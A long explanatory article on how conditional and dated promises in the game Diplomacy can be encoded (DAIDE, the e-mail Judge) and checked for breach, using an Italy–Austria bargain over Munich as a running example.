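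The language has no token specifically for promises. The closest is INS, a more forceful version of PRP. When the sender uses INS for something it can do alone, the recipient should expect it to happen "whether he likes it or not". INS is mainly for making demands, but Italy could use it instead of PRP to announce its withdrawal.

DAIDE illustrates IFF with a more elaborate message from England to Russia. If Russia does not build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, England proposes to support a Russian fleet into Sweden in spring 1902. Otherwise, England insists on supporting a German fleet there instead. The THN part contains an offer and the ELS part a threat. Players should word all their conditionals so that the recipient prefers the THN part, which would make it easier for a checker to tell promises from threats.

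### What the notation cannot express

An appendix to the syntax lists which expressions may go inside which others. PRP, AND and FOR take arrangements or parts of them. IFF is a complete message like PRP, not an arrangement, so it can go in front of a proposal but not inside one. If Italy sent PRP (IFF ...), the server would return the message as an error.

This makes IFF a conditional speech act of the kind Belnap and Krifka describe, because Italy has proposed nothing if Austria doesn't give its support. That fits the bargain over Munich well, but it also means players can't put a condition on one part of a package or propose a deal in which each side's promise has its own condition. One IFF can contain another after THN, which allows a chain of conditions, but the chain still ends in a separate message for each outcome.

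There are ways around the limit, and each changes the deal. Italy could propose both halves with AND:

```
PRP (AND (XDO ((AUS AMY SIL) SUP (ITA AMY BOH) MTO MUN))
         (FOR (SPR 1903) (DMZ (ITA) (TYR))))
```

Now Austria also promises something. If it says YES and then holds in Silesia, it is in breach, whereas under the IFF message it would merely have declined an offer. On the other hand, the "if" has gone. Nothing in the tokens frees Italy from leaving Tyrolia when Austria breaks its half. (The deal language of the automated negotiation competition, in which programs agree on lists of dated orders and zones, raises the same question.)

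Italy could also rewrite the condition with ORR and NOT, proposing that either Austria does not order the support or Italy leaves Tyrolia in the spring. The grammar allows this inside PRP, AND or another ORR. But this is the material conditional again, so Italy would get credit whenever Austria refused.

*A Testbed for Multiagent Systems* (Fabregues and Sierra 2009) defines a rival language in which a player commits to a formula. The formal definition builds formulas with "and" and "not" (and, from the sixth level, "then" in the sense of sequence), so a conditional commitment written with these is a commitment to the material conditional. This language can attach a condition to a term inside a proposal but not to the proposal itself, which is the reverse of DAIDE's limitation.

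An arrangement can also include IFF through SND, at level 120. Russia could propose to Italy that Italy send Austria a message that begins with IFF. Italy would keep that agreement by sending the message, whatever happened in Tyrolia.

The choice of conditions is also limited. After each phase, the server reports every order with its result:

```
ORD (FAL 1902) ((AUS AMY SIL) SUP (ITA AMY BOH) MTO MUN) (CUT)
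```

This line shows the submitted order and the adjudicated result separately, and a checker needs nothing else to decide whether Italy's condition was met. But result tokens such as CUT, BNC (the move bounced) and NSO (the supported unit had no matching order) appear only in the server's reports. Players can't use them in messages, so Italy has no direct way to say "if your support isn't cut".

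It could add the moves that might cut the support, starting with NOT (XDO ((RUS AMY WAR) MTO SIL)). It would also have to cover the German army in Berlin, which borders Silesia too, and the case in which the army in Munich attacks Silesia with enough support to dislodge the Austrians. The list is awkward even in this small position, and leaving out one unit would make the condition wrong. Italy can write a simpler condition if it wants to owe something only when its move succeeds. OCC names a unit in a province, and UNT stands for any unit, so FOR (FAL 1902) (OCC (ITA UNT MUN)) is a reasonable condition for "if I get into Munich".

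XOY, at level 110, lets players promise a return favour without yet specifying it. Italy could propose AND with the Austrian support in one bracket and XOY (ITA) (AUS), "Italy owes Austria", in the other. The context shows how much Italy owes, which here would be the value of one support. This reflects fairly well how people trade favours, but the promise sets no due date and names no act, so no set of Italian orders proves a breach. YDO is more concrete because it gives another power control of a unit, and that power then proposes the unit's orders each phase. Once the proposals arrive, a checker can compare the unit's orders with them.

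At level 80, players can also argue about whether someone broke an agreement. If Italy stays in Tyrolia, Austria can ask it to explain by sending EXP with the phase and Italy's old message. Italy can apologise with SRY, use REJ to deny sending the message, or reply with IDK, which here means that there is nothing to explain because its moves and its message do not conflict. IDK would be the right answer if Austria had never given the support.

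### Albert's rules for breach

The server relays messages but doesn't enforce agreements, so each program has to decide what counts as breaking one. Jason van Hal's notes, *Coding Press* (last revised in March 2013), record the rules he chose for his program Albert.

| Agreement | What the other power does to breach it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Peace (PCE) | Moves, retreats or supports another unit into a province with an Albert unit or centre, or one that borders only Albert's centres | Act of war; all other agreements end |
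| Alliance (ALY) | Nothing; allies have no required activity | None |
| Zone (DMZ) | Moves, retreats, builds or supports another unit into the zone | Act of war; all other agreements end |
| Order (XDO) | Does not do what it said it would do | None listed |

The rule for peace defines a vague word precisely enough for a program to check the orders for a breach. For instance, Wales borders only English centres, so a French move there would break a peace with Albert when it plays England. Van Hal relaxed this part of the rule for the late game, when England needs to pass through the Mid-Atlantic to help in the Mediterranean.

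Albert's rule for demilitarised zones is narrower than DAIDE's definition because it lists ways of entering the zone but does not mention staying there. If Italy agreed to demilitarise Tyrolia and then left its army there, it would break the agreement under DAIDE's definition but not under Albert's rule. The difference hardly matters for an empty province such as the English Channel at the start of a game, which is the kind of zone in the notes' examples, but it determines whether the bargain over Munich is broken. Two programs can therefore use the same token honestly and still disagree about who broke an agreement.

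Breaking one agreement can also void another. Suppose Austria and an Albert playing Italy have agreed to peace and a demilitarized zone in Tyrolia, and Austria attacks Venice. Albert then treats the zone as void, so it can enter Tyrolia without breaking its word. A checker that tracks only the zone would report a betrayal by Italy.

Albert also handles conflicts between agreements in a more refined way than DAIDE, whose rule is that the later agreement wins. Albert compares how long the two agreements last. If the new one lasts at least as long as the old one, it replaces the old one permanently. If the new one is shorter, Albert treats it as an exception and leaves the old agreement intact.

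Suppose Austria and Italy have agreed to make Tyrolia a permanent demilitarized zone, which neither may enter. One fall they agree that Italy will move an army from Venice to Tyrolia to prepare an attack on Munich. The agreed order lasts for only one phase, so Albert allows the move and treats the zone as back in force afterwards. A checker that checked only the zone would report the move as a breach, while one that treated the zone as cancelled would miss a real breach if Italy sent in a second army the next spring.

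The notes use Holland as an example of one agreement replacing another. England and France agree on a division of centres that gives Holland to England. They later agree that France gets it, then use NAR to cancel the second agreement. The two powers now have no arrangement about Holland. It does not return to England, because the second division lasted as long as the first and had already erased the first's terms for Holland.

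A turn could also end before the recipient of a proposal had a chance to reply. Van Hal therefore made Albert delay the signal that it is ready to process orders until every outstanding proposal has a reply or 25 seconds have passed.

Albert starts each game with a random tendency to deceive. When an enemy proposes something Albert would honestly reject, Albert may answer YES. It is honest with allies and neutral powers, and its own proposals are never deceitful. When Albert breaks an agreement, a researcher therefore can't assume that it changed its plan, because it may never have meant to keep the agreement.

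### How much of the language programs used

None of these rules covers dated or conditional promises, because Albert could not make them. *Albert v6.0* (2013) handled levels 10, 20 and 30, including peace, alliances, zones, orders, AND and ORR, but it had no FOR, IFF or XOY. It understood AND and ORR but did not produce them itself.

Albert was nevertheless ahead of its rivals. In an undated interview from before that version (Burgess, *Interview with David Norman*), Norman counted ten programs by nine authors. Seven did not negotiate, and the other three went no higher than the bottom two levels of negotiation. He said most programmers wanted to master tactics first. In 2009 Fabregues and Sierra wrote that the levels above 0 were "almost never used". Their own negotiating program used only the first level of their language, which has no dates.

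Seven human players once played a game with the full DAIDE language as their only means of negotiation. They chose phrases from menus, and the software translated these into tokens and back. The game exposed several gaps, mostly questions that players had tokens to ask but not to answer. This game seems to be the main practical test of the language's higher levels.

Later research moved away from DAIDE. Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, negotiates in free English with the help of a language model. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) contrasts it with programs that used DAIDE, including Albert, SillyNegoBot and DipBlue. Promises can still be encoded in DAIDE. SHADE-AI's Python package *DAIDE++* reads messages from every level up to 130, so it can check whether an encoding is well formed, but it doesn't show how programs would bargain with conditions.

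### Conditional orders in the e-mail Judge

The Judge, a program that runs Diplomacy games by e-mail, accepted conditional orders for future phases well before DAIDE existed. Ken Lowe wrote the original program in the late 1980s. The Judge's 1991 guide to orders, *Syntax for Orders*, gives an example in which a player writes orders for F1905M to units in Kiel and Munich. If no French army is in the Ruhr and a Russian unit is in Prussia or Silesia, Kiel attacks Berlin with support from Munich. Otherwise, Kiel attacks the Ruhr, again with support from Munich.

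Italy could use the same method for its withdrawal from Tyrolia:

```
PHASE Spring 1903 Movement
IF Italian Munich
Tyrolia -> Venice
ELSE
Tyrolia hold
```

*The Diplomacy Judge User's Manual* (Blau, 2004) explains that a condition can only test which units are where at the beginning of a phase. For example, when the spring 1903 movement phase (S1903M) begins, the Judge can check whether an Italian unit is in Munich and pick the order accordingly. Players can combine such tests with AND, OR and NOT, but the tests can't refer to anyone's orders. Players also can't use IF for the current phase, so no one can tell the Judge to attack only if an ally is attacking at the same time.

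"Support me into Munich" can mean that Austria must order the support, which only DAIDE's XDO can express, or that Italy must get into Munich, which only the Judge can test. If Austria orders the support and Russia cuts it, the DAIDE condition is met, but the Judge keeps the army in Tyrolia because Italy is not in Munich. If Austria declines and Italy gets in anyway because Berlin did not support Munich, the Judge sends the army to Venice, although Austria did nothing to earn that move.

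The more important difference is that these orders are not promises. Italy addresses them to the Judge, which stores them and reports them back to Italy, and Austria cannot see them. Italy can also delete them at any time with the command CLEAR. Italy no longer has to remember its plan, but Austria has to trust Italy as much as before. The orders would give Austria some security only if Austria could read them and Italy could not withdraw them once Austria had given its support.

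## How is a condition on another player's move or on the board checked?

DAIDE and the Judge can give different results for Munich because they test different facts. Players also make promises that depend on a private reply or on another player's attitude, which can't be checked from the orders or the map. So the first step in checking a condition is to decide what kind of fact would show whether it was met.

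### What settles the condition

| What settles it | Example | Where to look | When the answer is available | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted order | "If Russia attacks Silesia" | Russia's orders for that phase | When the players reveal their orders | Russia |
| Adjudicated result | "If I take Munich" | Orders and their result labels | Once the orders are resolved | Anyone whose orders affect the fight |
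| Board state | "If Germany has five centres after the fall" | The list of centres | After the fall retreats | Germany, and anyone who can reach its centres |
| Private act | "If France agrees" | Messages | When France replies, though only to those who see the reply | France |
| Motive | "If Russia turns hostile" | No record settles it | Perhaps never | Russia, and whoever decides what "hostile" means |

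The open-source engine diplomacy keeps histories of orders, results, positions and messages, which together cover everything in the table except motives. The engine stores the position under each phase as it was before that phase's orders took effect. Germany's centres after fall 1902 therefore appear under the next recorded phase, and a checker that looks under F1902M will get the old number.

Most of these conditions still need a definition. If Russia orders its army from Warsaw to Silesia and bounces, it has attacked Silesia, because the condition concerns the order. It is less clear whether Russia attacks Silesia by supporting a German move there. "Five centres" could mean exactly five or at least five. "If I take Munich" could refer to the result of the move or to the list of centres after the fall, and these can differ because Italy can enter Munich in spring without gaining the centre.

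Conditions about motives are the hardest to check. Games between language models sometimes include a private record of them. Duffy and colleagues' software prompts each model to rate the other powers on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally, and to state whether it intends to make the moves it has agreed to. A researcher could treat Russia as hostile once it rates Italy as Unfriendly or Enemy. But these answers are self-reported, and Italy can't see them when choosing its orders. It is better to replace the motive with an act, such as "if Russia orders a unit into a province where I have a unit or a centre", which resembles Albert's rule for peace.

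### "Support me into Munich", tested in two ways

So far, the condition of the Munich bargain has been Austria's matching order. But Italy might have meant that it must arrive in Munich with Austria's help. In a simplified form of the engine's notation, the two tests are:

```
ORDER TEST
order_history["F1902M"]["AUSTRIA"] contains "A SIL S A BOH - MUN"
order_history["F1902M"]["ITALY"] contains "A BOH - MUN"

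ARRIVAL TEST
the order test is met
result_history["F1902M"]["A SIL"] has no label
result_history["F1902M"]["A BOH"] has no label
```

| What happens in F1902M | Attack against defence | Order test | Arrival test | Is Italy in Munich? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria gives the support and the attack succeeds | 3 against 2 | Met | Met | Yes |
| Austria gives the support, but Russia cuts it | 2 against 2 | Met | Failed | No |
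| Austria gives the support, but another German army supports Munich from the Ruhr | 3 against 3 | Met | Failed | No |
| Austria gives no support, but neither does Berlin | 2 against 1 | Failed | Failed | Yes |

The tests disagree when Russia cuts the support and when the army in the Ruhr (added to the position for this case) saves Munich. In both cases Austria has used its army to help Italy, but Italy has gained nothing. Italy bears the risk of a failed attack under the order test, because it must leave Tyrolia anyway, while Austria bears it under the arrival test.

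If Italy enters Munich without Austria's support, both tests fail, but a check of the map alone, like the Judge's, would pass. Checking Austria's order as well as the map isn't enough either. If the German army leaves Munich and dislodges the Austrian army in Silesia, Austria has ordered the support and Italy is in Munich, but the support had no effect. The arrival test handles this case correctly because DPjudge marks the dislodged army's support as cut.

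Italy can also arrive with Austria's support without having needed it. If Austria gives its support and Berlin doesn't help Munich, the attack is three against one, and Italy would have won without Austria. A researcher can check whether the support was needed by replacing it with a hold and adjudicating the orders again. It would be harsh to make the condition require that the support was needed, though, since Austria couldn't have known what Berlin would do.

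The order test is the better default for Italy's wording, because "support" is the name of an order in Diplomacy and "into Munich" identifies the move it helps. If Italy had written "if you get me into Munich", the arrival test would fit better.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* also relies on orders. In one example, Turkey persuades Russia to attack Moscow and Warsaw, and the evidence includes Turkey's order in the next phase to support Russia's move from Ukraine to Moscow. This order counts as evidence whether or not Moscow fell. But Russia had asked Turkey to support a move to Moscow from St Petersburg. Turkey's order therefore passes if the test is "supports the attack on Moscow" and fails if the test specifies St Petersburg, even though the two players may have changed the plan.

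### Who can influence the condition

Russia alone decides whether it orders an attack on Silesia, but many players can affect whether the attack succeeds. In *The Math of Adjudication*, Kruijswijk draws a graph with an arrow from each order to the orders its success depends on. In one example, a German fleet moves from the North Sea to Norway with support from the Skagerrak. Its success depends on that support and on whether the Russian fleet in Norway manages to move out.

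Traced in the same way, the result of Italy's attack on Munich depends on every army in the running example, and those armies belong to four powers. Austria can meet the order test as long as Italy makes the expected move, but it can't guarantee that it will meet the arrival test. Italy can make the arrival test fail by withholding the support from Tyrolia, which makes the attack two against two (a promisor who blocks the condition is a separate problem).

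Some legal systems don't recognise an obligation if the promisor alone controls its condition. Article 1182 of the Philippine Civil Code, quoted in Lawyers in the Philippines' *Potestative conditions in contracts*, makes an obligation void if its condition depends on the debtor's "sole will" but lets it take effect if the condition depends on chance or a third person. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Condition that depends on the whim or the will of the obligor* (2009) has a similar rule for conditions that must be met before anything is owed, but it refers to the promisor's "whim".

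"I'll leave Tyrolia if I feel like it" commits Italy to nothing under either rule, so it should not count as a promise in a Diplomacy dataset. "I'll leave Tyrolia if I take Munich" is different because Germany and other players also affect whether Italy succeeds. A promise to leave "unless Russia turns hostile" falls in between, because Italy can escape it at any time if Italy alone decides what counts as hostile.

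Some conditions that the promisor controls should be kept, however, because a promise by Italy to spare the army in Tyrolia if Italy attacks Munich still commits it to something.

### True, but unknown when orders are due

Suppose Italy tells Austria, "If Russia attacks Silesia this fall, I'll support you there from Bohemia." Once Russia writes the order to attack, the condition is true, but Italy has to write its own orders without knowing that.

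Italy can be sure of keeping this promise only by ordering the support whether or not Russia attacks. If Italy isn't willing to do that, it should say, "If I learn before the deadline that Russia is going to attack Silesia, I'll support you there." Italy then has to give support if it is warned of an attack, even if the warning turns out to be false, but not if the attack is a surprise.

The difficulty can last much longer when the condition is a private act. Italy tells Austria before the spring, "If France agrees, I'll leave Tyrolia in S1903M." France tells Austria that it agrees, but nobody tells Italy, and Italy stays. On a literal reading, the condition was met and Italy broke its promise.

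Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, argue that many obligations arise only when the person has the relevant information. Their example is Uma, a doctor who has no obligation to treat her sick neighbour Sam until his daughter tells her he is ill. But a hospital has a duty to monitor its patients, so it can't excuse its failure to treat a patient's heart attack by saying it didn't know.

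The same distinction is useful in Diplomacy. Every player can see the orders and results of earlier phases, so conditions about them don't need the words "if I learn that". A condition about France's private reply does need them, because otherwise Italy would have to leave Tyrolia even if it never received the reply. Italy should count as having learned of the reply if the message arrived in time, even if Italy didn't read it. Otherwise, Italy could avoid its obligations by ignoring its messages.

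It also matters who reports that a condition has been met. Pacuit and colleagues distinguish the global history, which contains every relevant event, from each person's local history, which contains only the events that person has seen. A person knows something if it is true in every possible global history that fits their local history. Uma can learn from Sam's daughter that he is ill only because Pacuit and colleagues assume that the daughter wouldn't lie. In Diplomacy lying is always possible, so Austria's report that France has agreed doesn't give Italy knowledge in this sense. The condition should require a message from France to Italy, which can serve as the agreement even if France is insincere.

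Grossi et al. (2021) developed a logic in which either new information or a change in the facts can change what someone ought to do. A record of Italy's promise should likewise give both the date France agreed and the date Italy received word of it. If France agreed in the winter but Italy heard only after S1903M, the news came too late to meet the condition of an "if I learn" promise.

The promisee can make such disputes less likely by telling the promisor when the condition has been met. *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) describes misalignment, in which the promisee believes that a promise is in force but the promisor doesn't. In one example, Alice cancels an offer to sell Bob a book just as he pays for it, so Bob expects the book but Alice thinks she owes nothing. One remedy in Chopra and Singh's earlier work is to require the promisee to notify the promisor when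 the condition has been met. In Diplomacy, all players automatically see orders and results but not private messages, so Austria should ask France to write to Italy.

Researchers with the complete game file can test both versions of the condition. The engine can filter messages by role, so they can search all the messages to see whether France agreed, and only those visible to Italy to see whether Italy learned of it. They need more care when language models play, because a model may lose information it once had. Duffy and colleagues warn the model in their software's instructions that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders. A message from France may have reached the model playing Italy but be missing from the summary it uses to choose its orders.

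### And, or, unless

Players often combine conditions. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language for finding the state of a commitment by searching a database of events. The language joins events with "and", "or" and "except". Two events joined by "and" are dated to the later one, and two joined by "or" to the earlier one. "Except" is close to "unless". In one example, a merchant offers a discount on an order except when the customer uses a coupon.

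Applied to Diplomacy, with a rule for failure added, this gives:

| Condition | When it is met | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Once both have come true | As soon as either can no longer come true |
| P or Q | As soon as either comes true | Once neither can come true |
| P unless Q | Once P is true and the time for Q has passed without it | As soon as Q happens or P can no longer come true |

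An "unless" condition needs an end date. Suppose Italy says, "If you support me into Munich, I'll leave Tyrolia in the spring unless Russia takes Silesia." If the exception covers only what has happened by the start of S1903M, Italy can look at the board and decide. If it also covers what Russia does during S1903M, Italy has to order its army before it knows whether it must leave. Without an end date, it might never be possible to say that the condition has been met.

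The earlier reading is a sensible default here, so the condition becomes "Austria orders the support in F1902M, and there is no Russian unit in Silesia at the start of S1903M." If Russia attacks Silesia in the fall but bounces, the attack cuts the support but the exception doesn't apply, so Italy must still leave under the order test. If Russia takes Silesia, the promise doesn't require Italy to leave or to stay.

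Exceptions can also cover several powers. "Unless Russia and Turkey attack me" releases Italy from its promise only if both attack, while "unless Russia or Turkey attacks me" releases it if either does. Players can be careless with "and" and "or", so an annotator should write out which combinations of attacks would release Italy.

A condition that combines "and" with "or" may need parentheses, because the Judge otherwise evaluates it from left to right, according to *Syntax for Orders*. Without them, "Russian Silesia or Russian Prussia and German Berlin" always requires a German unit in Berlin. Many programming languages evaluate "and" first, so a Russian unit in Silesia would be enough on its own.

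### When the condition is a third party's promise

Austria might tell Italy, "I'll support you into Munich if Russia promises to stay out of Silesia." This condition concerns a message, so Austria can know before the deadline whether Russia has met it. With the wording "if Russia keeps its promise to stay out of Silesia," the condition concerns Russia's orders, which Austria won't see until it has submitted its own. An annotator must distinguish the two, because if Russia promises to stay out and then attacks, Austria owes the support only under the first wording.

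In Cupid, one commitment can be conditional on another being created, performed or violated. For example, a merchant can promise to ship goods if the customer commits within two days to paying for them, or promise a 110 per cent refund if it breaks its promise to ship. An annotator of Diplomacy messages can likewise record Russia's promise separately and state whether Austria's promise depends on Russia making, keeping or breaking its own.

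Austria could also avoid its obligation by never asking Russia for the promise. Mark Burgess's *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) helps here with a stricter account of conditional promises, in which a conditional offer is "not yet a promise" until someone has also promised the condition. If the promisor supplies the condition itself, the two promises together amount to an unconditional one. If a third party supplies it, the promisor must also promise to accept it from that party.

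This is too strict for most Diplomacy bargains, since Italy's offer over Munich binds Italy once Austria acts on it, even if Austria never promised to. But it does suggest that when Austria's help depends on Russia, Italy should ask Austria to add, "and I'll ask Russia today."

### A record that two annotators can fill in alike

*SPIN-Bench (2025)* instructs a language model to label each Diplomacy message with a 1 if it uses conditional thinking or planning, and a 0 if it doesn't. This helps to find messages with conditions, but the label doesn't identify the condition or how to check it. A fuller record for the antecedent could look like this:

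| Field | Munich bargain | Promise that depends on France |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "If you support me into Munich" | "If France agrees" |
| What settles it | Submitted order | Private act |
| Who must act | Austria | France |
| Test | An Austrian unit supports the move into Munich that Italy orders | France writes to Italy that it agrees to the withdrawal |
| Period | F1902M | From Italy's offer to the deadline for S1903M |
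| Where to look | Orders of Austria and Italy | Messages visible to Italy |
| Must the promisor learn of it? | No, the orders become public before S1903M | Yes |
| Who else can affect it | Italy, by changing its move | Austria, if it was supposed to ask France |
| What doesn't count | A promise of support without the order | Austria's report of France's answer |
| Joined with | Nothing | Nothing |
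| Answer | Met, failed, too early to tell, or record missing | The same choices |

Annotators should choose from fixed lists wherever possible and agree on defaults for common words. "Support" means the matching order, "attack" means a move order by that power's own unit, and "take" means that a unit enters the province. "Has five centres" means owns at least five. "Unless" means "and not", with the exception ending before the promisor has to act. If a message clearly departs from a default, the annotator follows the message and copies the words that justify the change.

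Both annotators should fill in every field except the answer before looking at the orders for the relevant period. Otherwise, an annotator who knows that Russia cut the support may be tempted to choose whichever test gives the fairer outcome. If Italy attacks from Tyrolia and Austria supports a move from Bohemia, both should enter "failed" and note that the support was void because Italy used the other army.

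## When does a promise about a later turn fall due, and when does it expire?

If we record whether the condition was met, we know whether Italy owes anything, but not when it must leave Tyrolia or how long it must stay away. For most of what follows, we assume that Austria ordered its support in F1902M, so the promise is in force.

Dates are easier to compare if the phases have numbers. Let S1901M be phase 1, and count five phases a year, including any retreat phase in which nobody has to retreat:

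phase number = 5 × (year − 1901) + k

Here k is 1 for spring movement, 2 for spring retreats, 3 for fall movement, 4 for fall retreats and 5 for the winter adjustment. F1902M is phase 8, S1903M is phase 11 and W1903A is phase 15.

### An act, a deadline and a state

Before F1902M, Italy could promise to leave Tyrolia next spring, to leave by the end of 1903, or to stay out from next spring until 1904. A checker has to treat these promises differently, even though they sound alike.

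Deontic logic, the logic of what people must and may do, includes work on obligations with a time limit, such as *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* by Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004). Broersen's later paper, *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, distinguishes achievement obligations, which require someone to bring something about, from maintenance obligations, which require someone to keep things as they are. In *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, Mallya, Yolum and Singh complain that earlier work on commitments concentrated on achievement, although real contracts are as likely to require maintenance, such as keeping a network running during business hours.

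Two tests are enough to write the three promises down:

```
clears(t)   in phase t, Italy orders any unit it has in Tyrolia to leave
            or disband, and orders no unit into Tyrolia
out(t)      no Italian unit is in Tyrolia after phase t
```

The last part of clears(t) stops Italy from moving one army out while another moves in.

| Italy's promise | Formula | Earliest proof that Italy kept it | Earliest proof that Italy broke it |
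|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll leave Tyrolia next spring" | clears(11) | Phase 11 | Phase 11 |
| "I'll leave Tyrolia by the end of 1903" | out(t) for at least one t from 11 to 15 | Phase 11 | Phase 15 |
| "From next spring I'll stay out of Tyrolia until 1904" | out(t) for every t from 11 to 15 | Phase 15 | Phase 11 |

The promise with a deadline uses the result rather than the order because Italy can try again if its first attempt bounces.

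*Commitments Among Agents* (2003) describes the two kinds of interval in the table as existential, where something must be true at one or more moments, and universal, where it must be true at every moment. Mallya and colleagues show that a promise over an existential interval can be judged kept as early as the first moment, but judged broken only at the end. The reverse holds for a universal interval. A checker that looks only at S1903M will therefore report that Italy has missed a deadline that is still two seasons away, or that it has kept a promise to stay out of Tyrolia until 1904 after a single spring.

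The intervals can also be nested. Mallya and colleagues give the example of a car company that offers a week's free rental at some point in January. Italy might promise Austria "a full year without me in Tyrolia before 1906". Italy keeps this promise if out(t) is true for every t from s to s + 4, for some starting phase s no later than phase 21 (S1905M). If Italy has not yet provided such a year and has a unit in Tyrolia after S1905M, it has broken its promise, even though 1906 is four phases away.

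### Kept, broken or not yet known

A checker that runs during a game sees only part of the record. Runtime verification, which checks a program's behaviour while it runs, has the same problem. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* uses three verdicts for such partial observations: true, false and inconclusive. For a promise in force, these become kept, broken and not yet known.

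*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same researchers, sets out two rules for choosing among the verdicts. Impartiality forbids a final verdict while later events in the record could still change it. Anticipation requires a final verdict as soon as every possible continuation leads to the same one. The checker that looked for Italy's departure in F1902M broke impartiality, because Italy could still leave in the spring.

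A checker can sometimes reach a verdict before a promise's interval ends by anticipating what can still happen. Nobody can build a unit in Tyrolia, which has no supply centre, so if Italy has stayed out through F1903R, it will certainly be out until 1904. If no Italian unit has to retreat, this is already certain after F1903M. If Italy promised instead to leave Tyrolia by the end of 1903 and still has an army there after F1903R, it can keep the promise only by removing that army in the winter, which requires having more units than centres. If it has enough centres to keep all its units, the checker can report the breach without waiting for W1903A.

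Promises without an end date are harder to judge. An attack can prove that Italy broke a lasting peace, but nothing before the end of the game can prove that Italy kept it. "I'll repay you some day" has the opposite problem, since Italy can always say that the day hasn't come. "Whenever you help me, I'll repay you at some point" has both problems. Bauer and colleagues discuss a property of the same form, that every request must eventually be acknowledged, which an unfinished record can neither prove nor disprove.

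To make verdicts on such properties more useful, they divide "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict is presumably true if every request so far has been acknowledged, and presumably false if one is still waiting. This would help a player track which favours are outstanding, but it would be an unfair measure of honesty. If an Italian army were still in Tyrolia after S1903M, Italy's promise to leave by the end of 1903 would be "presumably false", even though Italy may intend to leave in the fall and is entitled to wait until then.

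### Vague dates

Players rarely give phase numbers. Mallya and colleagues point out that a promise such as "I will send you the goods" has an implicit range of times, which speaker and hearer infer from context. Phrases about time therefore need default meanings, as "support" and "attack" do.

| Words | Talks in which Italy says them | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "Next spring" | Before F1902M | S1903M |
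| "Next spring" | Before S1903M | S1904M |
| "Next turn" | Before F1902M | S1903M |
| "For now" | Before F1902M | F1902M to W1902A |
| "We're at peace" | Before F1902M | From F1902M until someone gives notice |

If Italy says "next spring" in the talks before S1903M, it should mean spring 1904, because Italy could say "this spring" for the orders it is about to write. In an online game where players can send messages during the winter adjustment, "next spring" sent a few hours earlier, during that adjustment, would mean S1903M. If Italy says "next spring" in the spring talks while discussing an attack planned for that same season, the context probably overrides the default, and the phrase means the current spring.

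"Next turn" causes trouble when a file lists phases rather than turns. The retreats and adjustments after F1902M still belong to the fall turn. If any unit has to retreat, the next entry in the file is F1902R, and Italy has no order there for its army in Tyrolia. A checker that treats "next turn" as the next entry will report a breach. By default, "next turn" should mean the next turn's movement phase, unless the promised act belongs to another phase, as building a fleet does. (DAIDE's default for a single order also depends on the type of order.) Some players also say "next turn" when they mean the orders they are about to submit. If the units are in position for the promised support only in F1902M, the player more likely means those orders.

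When Italy tells Austria "I'll stay out of Trieste for now", it signals that it may change its mind later, but it has still made a promise. It is sensible to treat that promise as lasting until the players can next negotiate. Under the official rules, a promise made just before F1902M therefore covers F1902M, F1902R and W1902A, because the next negotiation comes before S1903M. Italy breaks its word if it enters Trieste in F1902M, but not if it waits until S1903M, by which time Austria has had a chance to ask for a renewal.

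If Italy and Austria agree that "we're at peace", the peace could last until the end of the game or until one side says otherwise. Withdrawing a promise that is already in force normally counts as breaking it, so Italy would break a whole-game peace by cancelling it, but could end a peace that lasts until notice without breaking its promise. Peace until notice is the better default in a game where most players expect their alliances to end, as long as the notice reaches Austria in time for it to change its orders. Austria is then still protected against a surprise. If a player says "peace to the end", the record should give the end of the game as the expiry date.

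Giving notice that a promise is over doesn't excuse a breach that came before the notice. If Italy attacks Austria in F1902M and announces the end of their peace that winter, the attack is still a breach. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, describes a similar rule for computer hardware, where a reset cancels future obligations but earlier failures still count.

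### Coming back early and leaving late

If Italy promises "I'll leave Tyrolia next spring" and moves from Tyrolia to Venice in S1903M, it may return in F1903M without breaking its promise. The promise required one act in one phase, and in Mallya and colleagues' model a satisfied commitment stays satisfied.

Even if Austria feels cheated, Italy's departure gives it some protection. Venice doesn't border Vienna, so the army can't take Vienna in F1903M. Centres change hands only after a fall turn, so an army that returns to Tyrolia that fall can't gain Vienna for Italy before the end of 1904. Trieste is less safe, because it borders Venice as well as Tyrolia. If Austria wants longer protection, it should ask Italy to stay out of Tyrolia until a stated date. An annotator who reads "leave" as a promise to stay away would have to choose the end date, with no basis in Italy's message for choosing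 one season over another.

The opposite case is an army that stays through the spring and leaves in the fall. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines partly by whether the obligation continues after the deadline has passed. Austria presumably still wants the army gone after S1903M, so it is reasonable to say that Italy still owes the departure. But then a checker that tests the promise in every phase will find another breach each season, and one army that stays put could produce more breaches than several separate lies.

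It is better to record one breach, dated S1903M, and add the date of any late departure. The late departure doesn't undo the breach. Forgiveness from Austria doesn't either, because in Mallya and colleagues' model nobody can cancel a commitment or release the promisor from it after a breach. Researchers studying how relationships recover can use both dates.

Compensation for a broken promise also needs a due date. Mallya and colleagues describe a car rental company that guarantees its cars for two days and promises to replace any that break down. A customer who rents on a Friday can't get a replacement for a car that breaks down on Saturday, because the office is closed until Monday. They call this the warranty paradox. Italy could create the same problem by promising to stay out of Tyrolia through 1903 and, if it doesn't, to let Austria into Venice in F1903M. If Italy breaks the promise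 in the spring, Austria can claim Venice in the fall. If Italy breaks it in F1903M, the orders for Venice are already in, so it is too late to compensate Austria that turn. The compensation should fall due in 1904, after Italy's last opportunity to break the promise.

### The Munich bargain, phase by phase

Here is how the original promise, to leave Tyrolia in S1903M, turns out in several versions of the game. Austria orders its support in every version, so the promise comes into force in F1902M.

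| What happens | Verdict after F1902M | Verdict after W1902A | Verdict after S1903M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army moves to Venice in S1903M | Not yet known | Not yet known | Kept |
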